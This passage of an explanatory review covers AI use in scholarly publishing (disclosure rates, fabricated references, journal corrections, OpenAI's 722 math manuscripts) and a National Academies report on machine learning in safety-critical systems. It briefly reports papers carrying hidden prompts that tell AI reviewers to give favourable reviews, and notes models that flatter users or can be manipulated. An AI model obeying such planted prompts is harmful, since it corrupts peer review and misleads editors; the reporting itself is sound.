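Those rules usually follow the first principle. *An Introduction to Generative Artificial Intelligence for Academics* reports that many journals and institutions have policies, which typically require authors to disclose AI-generated content. Its own advice is stricter than the 2024 statement. It says researchers may look at generated text as an example but should never copy it into work for the public.

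Use of AI is easier to measure across a whole field than in one paper. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) looked for words that became unusually common after chatbots arrived. If a word such as "delves" would normally appear in 1 percent of abstracts but appears in 5 percent, a model probably helped with at least 4 percent. They estimated that at least 13.5 percent of biomedical abstracts from 2024 were written with a language model's help. The method cannot identify which ones, because people also use these words without a model.

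Very few authors disclose their use of AI. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-Assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) examined about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that explicitly disclosed AI use. Even if only one in ten of those papers had used AI, the disclosure rate among them would be about 1 percent. Some authors who disclosed nothing broke no rule, because journals often exempt light language editing. But AI writing grew about as fast at journals with a policy as at those without one, so the policies seem to have had little effect. Disclosing AI use may invite suspicion, and authors are unlikely to be caught if they don't disclose it.

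Invented references are easier to prove, because anyone can check whether the cited work exists. A conservative estimate puts their number at 146,932 in 2025 alone, and they were most common in fields that adopted AI quickly. Preprint servers and journals caught only a fraction of them. Scientists made citation errors long before generative AI, as Nature noted in a 2026 feature, but a citation with a mistyped page number still refers to a real paper.

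Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues found a rising rate of fake references in biomedical papers and want publishers to check references automatically before peer review. They also propose screening papers already in print and giving fabricated references their own category in research integrity databases, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Several publishers told Nature that they were exploring screening tools or building their own. Checking references is a better use of effort than trying to detect AI prose, because a computer can quickly establish that a reference exists, though someone still has to read the cited paper to see whether it supports the claim.

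Newer models may make the 2025 figures obsolete. In late November, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a digest from a news site that tracks withdrawn papers, carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". If hallucinated references do disappear, the remaining errors will be harder to find, because a citation to a real paper that does not support the claim passes an automatic check.

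The same month, Retraction Watch reported that some published papers contained prompts telling AI reviewers to give them a good review. The prompts work only if a reviewer gives the manuscript to a chatbot and trusts the answer, which goes against the fourth principle.

### The 2026 report on correcting the record

A consensus committee led by the cell biologist Randy Schekman has since examined how journals should handle published errors. Its statement of task, in the National Academies' *Maintaining the Reliability of the Scientific Record* (2026), covers corrections, retractions and the incentives to make them. Neither the statement of task nor the Academies' online summary of the report mentions AI, but the committee's recommended procedures would apply to an AI error as to any other.

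The committee found the present system too slow. *NASEM Urges Academic Journals to Correct Errors Faster* (Wen, 2026), a Chinese summary of Nature's coverage, reports that journals seldom disclose when they first learned of a problem, so nobody knows how long they take to act, but that papers are typically about 2.4 years old when retracted. The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* gives the committee's timetable. Editors should assess a concern within 4 weeks of learning of it. By week 12, they should have published a notice, possibly an interim one, or be deciding the case. Most cases should be over by week 25.

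The committee also wanted editors to judge whether a paper is reliable without waiting for its authors' institution to decide whether anyone committed misconduct. This suits AI errors because a scientist who failed to check a chatbot's references may have been careless rather than dishonest, and readers need the correction either way. Schekman told reporters that the committee hoped to lower the psychological barrier to correcting honest mistakes. A separate database category for fabricated references could raise that barrier again unless it recorded the error without implying intent.

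Even the faster timetable is meant for one complaint at a time, which is too slow if more than 100,000 invented references can appear in a single year. It would help more if journals followed the committee's advice to look for problems themselves, for instance by auditing everything they have published. C. K. Gunsalus, a research ethics specialist at the University of Illinois, called the timetable and the searches sensible and useful, but told Nature that some other recommendations repeat familiar norms that are hard to enforce.

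The Academies had planned to release the report on November 19, 2026, but paused when they learned of errors in its references. In *US Academies*, an article on the Israeli science site Hayadan, Blizovsky (2026) wrote that the journal Science had found references that looked fabricated. The National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) says instead that some citations had the wrong first names for authors, but that every cited work was real and relevant. Staff had added references while revising the report after peer review, and nobody did the final check that the Academies' policy requires. The report came out on November 24 with corrections and an apology.

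The Academies did not explain where the wrong names came from. They ran the report's text and the passages around the faulty references through an AI detector, which flagged nothing. That is weak evidence about the references, because a person can write every sentence of a report and still use a chatbot to complete a citation. Reference software and tired people also get names wrong. The National Academies Press promises to disclose generative AI use when it contributes substantively to a publication, but that might not cover help with a bibliography. The staff had checked the citations thoroughly earlier in the year but then changed the text, and citations need to be checked after the last change, just as a model does after retraining.

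### 722 mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported in "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts" (October 2026) that the company withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

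The release disclosed the model's role, so it met the main requirement of the first principle, but verification was uneven. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026) that about 45 percent of the papers, roughly 325 manuscripts, came with computer-checkable proof code. Lean, the proof-checking language, accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it catches slips such as a wrong sign. A mathematician still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one described in the paper, but this takes far less time than checking the whole proof.

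The other 400 or so needed human readers. If each took a specialist one week, one person would need about eight years to read them all, and the model could produce more in the meantime. Under the 2024 principles, people who publish AI-generated results are accountable for their accuracy. OpenAI posted the manuscripts before correcting them, which left much of the checking to others. The error rate cannot be inferred from the three withdrawals, because nobody could have read all 722 manuscripts in one day.

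The correction was impressively fast compared with the usual 2.4 years, but these were some of the most closely watched papers of the year. Few people will look for a sign error in an ordinary paper by an unknown author. Mathematics is also the field where machines can do the most checking. For the study of 40 schools, a computer could confirm that the references exist and that the script produces the published number. It could not determine from the script and scores alone whether a school had recorded its pupils' results honestly, or whether the two schools with falling scores belonged in the average.

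## The 2025 report on safety-critical machine learning: the reliability gap

On October 22, 2025, the National Academies released *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, a consensus report on physical systems that contain machine learning, such as automated vehicles, health-care robots and power grids. A surgical robot's mistake, for example, may injure a patient before anyone notices it. The report does not focus on purely digital systems such as chatbots, and it describes the field as of the end of 2024.

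The committee argued that machine learning components make far more errors than safety engineers can accept in systems that can kill people, and that better training alone will not reduce those errors enough.

### From statistics to safety

Training adjusts the millions or billions of numbers in a neural network to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors on its training examples. The loss rarely reaches zero, and even a network with zero loss can fail on an image it has never seen. Mathematicians can prove limits on such failures, but according to the National Academies committee, the proofs depend on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

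Training also favors common cases. Suppose a model learns from 10,000 street scenes, ten of which show a wheelchair user crossing at night. One version gets only those ten wrong, for an error rate of 0.1 percent. Another gets those ten right but 20 ordinary scenes wrong, for an error rate of 0.2 percent. Ordinary training favors the first version because its error rate is lower. If a rehabilitation hospital then opens on the route, the rare scene becomes common and the first version's error rate rises. The National Academies committee saw the same problem in medical imaging, when a system trained at a university hospital is used at a hospital that treats veterans or rural patients.

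Engineers could guard against failures on unfamiliar inputs if they knew which situations the training data covered, but coverage is hard even to define for images. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Almost every new picture is far from all the training pictures when compared pixel by pixel. Software that looks for unfamiliar inputs can miss them, because it also learns only the features that mattered in training. The National Academies committee described a drone that learned to race and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily beat it.

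Safety standards can require extremely low failure rates. The committee expected that learned components would never be perfect, so it concluded that safety must come from the whole system, for example from extra sensors, fault detection and more cautious behavior when uncertainty is high. It also wanted components to "maintain verified levels of accuracy" in all the conditions they are designed for. These two demands are compatible if the verified level can be modest and the rest of the system compensates for the remaining errors.

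The premises about learning are well supported, but the premise about standards is weaker because the required failure rate varies greatly between uses.

### Safety integrity levels

Safety integrity levels (SILs) for protective functions run from 1, the least demanding, to 4, the most demanding. The National Academies committee suggested that traffic lights might need SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls SIL 4. Higher levels require more backup components, more rigorous testing and tighter limits on how people use the system.

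The committee did not give the numbers behind the levels. They come from IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety, which treats functions in constant use differently from those needed only rarely, such as an emergency shutdown:

| Level | In constant use: dangerous failures per hour | Rarely needed: chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
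| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The committee called an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, a common baseline for safety-critical systems. That rate is at the strict end of this standard's strictest level. An emergency function that failed 3 percent of the time would be in the SIL 1 range, although the standard also has rules for how engineers develop and check the function.

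Engineers do not usually measure such rates for software, which fails because of design mistakes rather than wear. The standard therefore relies mainly on careful development methods to prevent those mistakes. The committee observed that these methods generally do not suit machine learning, which has no written specification to check against. This mismatch is a more basic obstacle than any difference in percentages.

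### Comparing 97.0 percent with one in a billion

The report's best-known comparison, made in its summary, is between an image classifier that is right 97.0 percent of the time and a safety target of 99.9999999 percent. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, made much the same comparison in the National Academies news article *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings* and called the difference a "critical gap".

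The 97.0 percent comes from Tan and Le's *EfficientNet* (2019), which tested models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. This is *top-5* accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. The model's first guess was right only 84.3 percent of the time. The committee called the model the best-performing algorithm of its day, but by the end of 2024 the paper was five years old and better models existed.

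The gap looks even wider when measured by the first-guess error rate of almost 16 percent, though many of those errors would not matter on a road. For example, ImageNet's 1,000 categories include more than 100 breeds of dog, and a car only has to detect that a dog is there.

Chapter 1 of the report gives different figures, 95 percent for the classifier and 99.99999999 percent for the target. The second figure has one nine too many, because it corresponds to an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰, while the same passage sets the target at 10⁻⁹.

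A more serious problem is that the comparison mixes units. The classifier's figure counts errors per image, while safety engineers normally state the target as dangerous failures per hour. If a car's camera takes ten pictures a second, or 36,000 an hour, a classifier that is wrong 3 percent of the time would make 1,080 errors an hour. If every error were dangerous, the classifier could be wrong on no more than about 3 pictures in 100 trillion to meet the target.

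Most errors are not dangerous, because the classifier often corrects them when the next picture arrives a tenth of a second later. But a classifier that misidentifies an object once may misidentify it in the next 50 pictures too. Safety depends on how often an error lasts long enough, at a bad enough moment, to hurt someone. Nobody can work that out from an ImageNet score, so the comparison does not measure the size of the gap.

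### Backups and shared failures

Engineers can make a system safer than its parts by installing several components, or channels, and relying on at least one being right. Suppose each of six channels is wrong 3 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all six are wrong at once with probability 0.03⁶, or about 7 times in 10 billion.

Errors are seldom fully independent. Suppose 1 percent of each channel's failures have a shared cause that disables all of them at once, such as thick fog or the same gap in the training data. These shared failures alone occur in 0.03 × 0.01 of cases, or 3 in 10,000, and adding channels does not reduce them:

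| Channels | All fail, if errors are independent | All fail, if 1 percent of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 2 | 9 in 10,000 | 12 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 3 in 100,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 6 | 7 in 10 billion | 3 in 10,000 |

To get down to one in a billion, no more than about one failure in 30 million could have a shared cause.

The committee's suggestion to add radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, is sensible because these sensors have different weaknesses from cameras. But a car can still fail if its software misinterprets what they detect. In 2018 an automated Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The perception software kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, which delayed the braking.

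More channels can also mean more false alarms. If a car brakes whenever any of its six channels reports an obstacle, and each channel independently falsely reports one in 3 percent of clear scenes, the car will brake for no reason in about 17 percent of them.

Even if a design reached the target, testing alone could hardly prove it. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a dangerous failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would take 34 years to log those hours.

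### The record of driverless cars

Driverless taxis are the best available test of the committee's argument, because they use machine learning to perceive the road and have driven many miles without a driver. The committee's evidence on car crashes was limited. Its chapter on risks cited the Uber death and more than 3,000 crashes reported to federal regulators since 2021, but not the number of miles driven, so readers can't tell whether the cars are dangerous or just drive a lot.

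Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, describe further problems with the federal crash data. The reporting rule also covers cars that only assist a human driver, companies have often reported the same crash more than once, and many of the incidents are trivial. The researchers removed duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records on highly automated vehicles to 977 incidents.

Better evidence was available before the committee's cut-off. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a 2024 study of 7.1 million driverless miles by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which found 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury than among human drivers. Waymo has since published results for 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas:

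| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent lower |

The first row represents about three Waymo crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The comparison group is drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, with more weight on the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most. For the second row, Waymo raised the human rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

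Waymo has an interest in these results, so the study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an important check on them. They relied on Waymo's mileage figures but read each crash description themselves and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent).

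The result varied by city. In Phoenix, Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate, but in San Francisco it was only 35 percent lower. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but Waymo had only two such crashes there.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which lowers the number of injuries but cannot explain the lower number of crashes overall. The human group also includes older cars without modern safety features, which could skew the comparison, so a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than the newer cars and 92 percent fewer than human-driven cars in general.

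The evidence covers only one company's driving, in cities with little snow and not on freeways. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a separate result on deaths. IIHS president David Harkey concluded in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Other robotaxi companies publish few mileage figures or none, so nobody can make the same comparison for them.

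The results still support the committee's main conclusion, that a system can be much safer than its learned parts. Waymo combines several kinds of sensors, limits where its cars operate and has people who can advise a car remotely when it meets something unusual. Its record also shows that machine learning can be integrated into at least one safety-critical use. This counts against the argument of the New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, that the economic benefits of machine learning will stay "sharply limited" because it is difficult or impossible to integrate into such uses.

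### Risk on the road and in the air

A car can be much safer than a human driver and still be far from a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US death rate from human driving at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. The table converts this and other rates to events per billion hours, assuming average speeds of 30 miles per hour nationally and 20 in Waymo's cities, and two hours per flight:

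| Activity | Event | Events per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Human driving, whole US | Death | 330 to 420 |
| Human driving, Waymo's cities | Crash with serious injury or death | About 4,200 |
| Waymo | Crash with serious injury or death | About 200 |
| Airline flight, 2022 | Fatal accident, as a risk to one passenger | About 55 |
| Aviation-style target | Catastrophic failure of one kind | 1 |

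Society allows people to drive even though they miss the 10⁻⁹ target by a factor of more than 300. Airlines' overall accident rates miss it too, because the target does not cover everything that can go wrong on a flight. Aviation regulators started from about one catastrophic accident caused by system failures per 10 million flight hours, then divided that allowance among an assumed 100 kinds of failure, which gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each kind. A car's overall crash rate, which includes crashes caused by other drivers, is therefore not directly comparable with the target.

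Waymo has not driven enough to show that its cars meet that target. At 20 miles per hour, its 271.3 million miles amount to about 14 million hours, less than half a percent of the 3 billion hours that testers would need.

Acceptable risk differs between domains for good reasons. A car with a fault can often pull over, while an aircraft must keep flying, and an airliner crash can kill hundreds of people. Acceptable risk also depends on what the system replaces. A driverless taxi replaces a human driver, who may be tired or drunk, so even an imperfect one can save lives. A learned flight controller that performed no better could cause deaths, because it would replace systems that almost never fail.

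The public may also judge a machine more strictly than a person. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. That expectation is partly reasonable, because a faulty software update could affect every car in a fleet on the same day, whereas a drunk driver endangers the people nearby. A good average safety record gives limited protection against such a failure.

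Teoh and colleagues add that a driverless service is not necessarily "safe" just because it has a lower crash rate than human drivers. The human drivers in their comparison include drunk, distracted and aggressive ones. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to beat, but researchers lack good data on how many miles they drive.

### Two engineering cultures

The committee says its most important finding is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and have little contact with each other.

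Machine learning researchers tend to look for general-purpose methods and judge a model in isolation, often by its average score on a shared test. They seldom write formal specifications or work through how each part could fail and what would follow, both routine in safety engineering. Safety engineers want parts they can understand and trace to a requirement. The National Academies committee reported that many safety standards do not directly address machine learning, and that some forbid certain uses of it.

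The committee was especially critical of machine learning researchers, who it said "appear ready to enter safety-critical domains without carefully examining all the risks". It offered no survey or other measurement of the divide, so the finding rests mainly on its members' experience in both fields. That experience is reasonable evidence that research habits differ, but weaker evidence about companies. The committee acknowledged that carmakers and researchers were already working to bring the two approaches together.

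Waymo, for example, says it prepares a safety case before releasing a new version of its driving system, then uses crash data to check whether its judgment was right. Safety cases come from safety engineering, and Waymo applies them to vision software trained on data. A company that carries passengers has much stronger reasons to combine safety engineering with machine learning than a researcher who publishes a better ImageNet score.

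## The 2025 report on safety-critical machine learning: engineering method and research agenda

To bring the two cultures together, the committee adapted the safety engineers' usual process, the *V-model*, to machine learning. The model is named after the shape of its diagram. Engineers work down the left side from requirements to design, build the system at the bottom, then work up the right side, verifying the parts and validating the whole. They want to find mistakes early, because mistakes found late cost far more to fix. The committee kept these phases, changed what engineers do in each, and added a loop that continues after the system goes into use.

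In one of the committee's examples, a car cannot identify an object 100 meters ahead. Suppose the object is a knee-high delivery robot that has stopped in the road at night, and the car's training data contain no delivery robots.

### Requirements and design

Designers begin with a catalog of scenarios that together cover the car's whole operational domain. Entries might include turning right across a crosswalk or merging onto an expressway, in various weather, with pedestrians or parked cars nearby. The catalog should also include deliberate attacks. A warehouse robot needs a fairly short list, but a car needs a longer one because city streets are much less predictable. The delivery robot would come under an entry such as "stationary object in the lane, at night, on a dry road".

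Training examples take the place of the written specification that a conventional component would get at this stage, because nobody can specify in pixels what a vehicle looks like. For each scenario and each learned component, designers decide how many examples they need and how the examples must vary. They train on a trial batch and plot how accuracy improves with more data. Suppose the error rate is 8 percent with 10,000 pictures and halves each time the number of pictures quadruples. Reaching 1 percent would take 640,000 pictures, and reaching one in a billion would take 64 quintillion. Designers therefore choose a feasible target and plan for the rest of the system to handle the remaining errors.

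The design also needs two kinds of alarm. A *novelty detector* on each learned component warns that an input is unlike anything the component was trained on. An *operational domain detector* warns that the car has left the conditions its designers planned for. The delivery robot is unfamiliar but within the domain. A snowstorm would take a car designed for dry roads out of its domain even if every object in view were familiar.

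To train the domain detector, developers collect examples of every way the car could leave its domain, then choose how sensitive the detector should be. If it checks once a second and one check in 1,000 is a false alarm, it will interrupt the car needlessly about every 17 minutes. A less sensitive detector will miss more real departures. If the detector uses learned vision to recognize fog, it can also make the same kinds of mistakes as the components it protects.

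Data for the novelty detector are harder to collect because once developers have pictures of a new object, they usually want to train the car to recognize it. The committee suggested varying known objects instead, for example by changing the height, color and speed of other vehicles.

A separate team should verify the system, using data it has specified and collected itself. The committee thought that if several teams independently wrote similar requirements, that would be an important sign they were valid. But teams with similar backgrounds can overlook the same things. Two teams in a city without delivery robots, for example, would probably both leave them out.

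### Implementation and cautious action

During implementation, developers collect the data, train the components and find out why the components make errors. Some errors come from too little data (*epistemic* uncertainty), and others from noise or missing information (*aleatoric* uncertainty). At 100 meters in the dark, the delivery robot may appear in the camera image as a gray smudge a few pixels wide. Training on more images like this will not help much, but a better camera might.

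Developers should also aim for lower error rates in the scenarios where mistakes do the most harm. They can do this by giving those mistakes more weight in training, for example by counting one missed pedestrian as much as 100 missed traffic cones.

Each component must report how uncertain it is, so that the car can act accordingly. If a component is uncertain about an object, the committee would have the car slow down, move closer, and perhaps turn up its headlights. But if the object is novel and looks able to move, the car should keep well away from it.

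Slowing down early gives the car much more time to decide whether to stop. Suppose it is traveling at 20 meters per second (about 45 miles per hour) when it detects an object 100 meters ahead. If it brakes gently, losing 2.5 meters per second each second, it needs 80 meters to stop, so at full speed it must decide within one second. If it immediately starts slowing to half that speed, it can take six seconds and decide when it is 20 meters away, where the object looks four times as tall as at 80 meters. However, a car that brakes for every plastic bag annoys its passengers and may be hit from behind.

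### Verification and its limits

The verification team measures error rates, calibration and the performance of both kinds of detector in every scenario. It also checks whether the model relies on shortcuts, as one system did when it used snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. Testers can catch this by changing the background and seeing whether the answer changes.

Novelty detection is the hardest part to verify because it can fail without warning. A detector compares the network's internal summary of a new object with its summaries of known ones. The committee called these networks "lazy" because they learn only the features that their training task requires. To tell a cardboard box from a pedestrian or a bus, a network may need only height and width. If the delivery robot is the size of a large box, and training did not require the network to learn about wheels, its summary of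 the robot will match its summary of a box. The detector will not flag the robot as new, and the car may pass close to it at full speed, treating it as an object that will not move.

More varied training data make this less likely, but developers cannot know whether they have included every feature that will matter. More generally, according to Finding 3-7 of the report, the detectors are valid only if the training data vary in all the important ways that future novelties will, and nobody can check this before deployment. If testers kept 20 kinds of object out of the training data and the detector flagged 19 of them, the 95 percent detection rate would apply only to objects the testers had already thought of. A fair test would need a sample of the novelties the car will actually meet.

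### The outer loop

When the detector does work, the car records its encounter with the delivery robot, and engineers work out what the object was. They retrain the vision system on pictures of delivery robots and change the planning software so that it expects such objects to move. The 2025 committee called this process the outer loop and considered it necessary for any system in an "open world", where new things keep appearing. It resembles the retraining cycle that the 2023 committee proposed for the Air Force.

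But the loop can correct only errors that someone notices. If the car misclassifies the robot as a box and passes it safely, nobody will have reason to look at the recording. Cars could catch some of these errors by flagging contradictions, such as a "box" that rolls away.

The National Academies committee also asked whether engineers could estimate how many kinds of object are missing from their data. A statistical rule developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good provides a partial answer. If a fleet has identified 100,000 objects and 20 kinds have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next object is of a new kind is about 20 in 100,000. This estimate would help a company decide when to expand its service, but it holds only if the streets stay the same and the cars recognize new kinds as new.

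### Conformal prediction: a 99 percent guarantee

The committee illustrated usable uncertainty with *conformal prediction*, which produces a set of possible labels instead of a single one. In its example, the 99 percent prediction sets for three photographs of a fox squirrel all included the right label.

Suppose the car's developers set aside 1,000 labeled pictures that they did not use in training. They then take these steps:

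1. For each picture, they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. A high score means the classifier did badly.
2. They sort the scores and take the 991st smallest as the cut-off. The number 991 is 99 percent of 1,001, rounded up.
3. For each new picture, the car keeps every label whose score would be at or below the cut-off.

With a cut-off of 0.95, the car keeps every label that the classifier gives a probability of at least 5 percent. If those labels are "box", "trash can" and "dog", the car should drive as if the object were a dog.

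If the new picture and the other 1,000 are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of the 1,001 pictures is equally likely, the new picture's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The score is above the cut-off in only 10 of those places, so the set contains the right label with a probability of at least 991/1,001, or just over 99 percent. Exchangeability is the only condition, so the guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, which produces larger sets.

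The 99 percent is an average over all the calibration samples the developers might have drawn. For one particular sample of 1,000, the true figure will usually be between 98.3 and 99.5 percent. It is also an average over scenes, which is how distribution shift can break the guarantee:

| Scenes | Sets that contain the right label |
|---|---|
| Day | 99.9 percent |
| Night | 82 percent |
| All driving, 5 percent of it at night | 99 percent |
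| All driving, 50 percent of it at night | 91 percent |

If the company starts a night service, the share of wrong sets rises about ninefold with the same software. Developers can reduce this problem by calibrating separately for each scenario, which takes at least 99 pictures per scenario for a 99 percent target. Separate calibration would not help with the delivery robot, because a set cannot contain a label that the classifier lacks.

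### The research agenda

The committee listed ten research gaps. Here they are by subject, with what each would do for the car:

| Subject | Gaps | What researchers should develop | Use for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1, 2 | Tools to specify and collect data; public benchmarks for safety-critical tasks | Reveal that no picture shows a delivery robot |
| Learning | 3, 4 | Algorithms for scenario-based training; ways to prevent or detect shortcuts | Work as well at night as by day |
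| Explanation | 5 | Ways to trace a prediction to parts of the input or to training examples, even in large models | Show why it mistook the robot for a box |
| Uncertainty | 6, 7 | General ways to represent and calibrate uncertainty about complex predictions | Predict where the robot might go, as well as what it is |
| Verification | 8 | Proofs for larger networks, and entirely new approaches | Prove that small changes to a picture cannot hide the robot |
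| Evaluation | 9, 10 | Tests of whole systems throughout their lives; measures for specific tasks and conditions | Measure how often it passes too close |

The benchmarks the committee wanted may bring the most benefit for the effort, because they would let researchers compete on safety using habits they already have. ImageNet shaped a decade of vision research by giving everyone the same score to improve. The new data sets would divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm in each could be. A model would have to keep the total risk low even if rare scenarios became common.

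None of the ten gaps on the list is specifically about novelty detection, though the committee asked for benchmarks that cover it and raised several open questions about it. This is surprising because the committee's method depends heavily on novelty detection, and its summary lists the ability to recognize unfamiliar inputs as one of four qualities that make a component "fit for safety".

### Network verification in 2025 and 2026

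Verification is one of the easiest gaps to track because researchers hold a yearly competition. A verification tool tries to prove that a network gives an acceptable output for every input in some range, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given one. The leading tools calculate limits on the output of each part of the network. If the limits are too loose to decide whether every output is acceptable, the tool splits the problem into smaller ones, whose number can grow exponentially.

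The committee, citing the 2023 competition, judged verification to be "orders of magnitude behind" the best vision models. The competition has grown since. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 main sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 24 sets. The tool α,β-CROWN won both years, and in 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 percent.

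That percentage shows how well the tools handle the problems their community chose. The winning team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 sets. The largest network has 138 million parameters, while foundation models have billions. One set concerns an object detector for images of only 52 by 52 pixels. Another covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimeter, far smaller than the vibrations of a moving car. The committee's judgment therefore still holds.

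In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. The winner gave one, and another leading tool gave 94. The organizers eventually want tools to supply proofs that others can check, which would be very important if a regulator relied on the tools.

Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the AI coding tool Claude Code to write the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months. It solved 3,108 problems with no recorded wrong answers. AI may therefore speed up work on verification, though nobody can yet verify the largest AI models.

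### Robustness to attack

The committee reported that the best vision models resisted attacks on little more than 70 percent of pictures in RobustBench, a standard test. In that test, attackers alter pictures slightly to make a model misclassify them. The score can fall if someone invents a better attack. A stricter measure, certified accuracy, counts only pictures for which a tool has proved that no alteration within a set limit can cause an error. Ladner and colleagues give results for classifiers trained to make such proofs easier:

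| Picture collection | Largest change to each pixel, as a share of its full range | Correct on unaltered pictures | Proved correct under every such change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8 percent | 84 percent | 66 percent |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.1 percent | 57 percent | 35 percent |
| TinyImageNet | 0.4 percent | 41 percent | 28 percent |

The training makes the classifier much less accurate on ordinary pictures. In the second row, it is wrong on 43 percent of them, which would make it useless in a car. The certified figures may be slightly too low, because the tool ran out of time on about 5 percent of the problems. But they cover only faint changes to each pixel, and a few stickers on a stop sign can fool a vision system with changes that exceed those limits.

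### The verdict on foundation models

The committee saw promise in foundation models because they have broad knowledge and can turn ordinary language into formal specifications. But it found that their size made it virtually impossible to explain their outputs or trace an error to its cause. The models also generate false information, give users the answers they seem to want, and can be manipulated. The committee concluded that their performance "falls short of safety standards", and elsewhere it described large language models as "not yet ready" for safety-critical uses. Some commercial robots already use these models, so a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards could now lead to physical harm.

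This verdict applies to the models of 2024. Today's models are much more capable, which weakens the objection about performance but not the one about tracing errors. A sensible compromise is to use them during design, when engineers can check their output before it affects a moving car. For example, the committee suggested the models could generate training data. They could also propose scenarios the designers had forgotten, such as a delivery robot stopped at night.

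### Rival approaches

Researchers at the University of York did much to develop safety cases, including Tim Kelly, whose 1998 thesis on them the committee cites. In 2021, York researchers published AMLAS, a method for building a machine learning model's safety case alongside the model. Its six stages are defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, developers produce evidence and the part of the written argument that it supports.

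The two approaches overlap, and a company could easily use both, but the York method centers on the argument, while the National Academies committee concentrated on the engineering. The York method would make the car's developers claim in writing that their data cover the objects it is likely to meet, and a reviewer could then ask whether those data include delivery robots. It would not provide a better novelty detector.

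Neuro-symbolic AI is a bigger departure because it changes the technology itself, combining learned networks with explicit rules or knowledge that people can inspect. New Lines Institute's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* proposes that NIST's AI center convene experts to develop measures for safety-critical neuro-symbolic systems. A second group would consider whether civilian systems need "Autonomy Readiness Levels", which would rate how well a model performs on its own as circumstances change. The New Lines Institute also wants the National Science Foundation to set up a research institute for neuro-symbolic AI, at an initial cost of $80 million to $100 million over five years.

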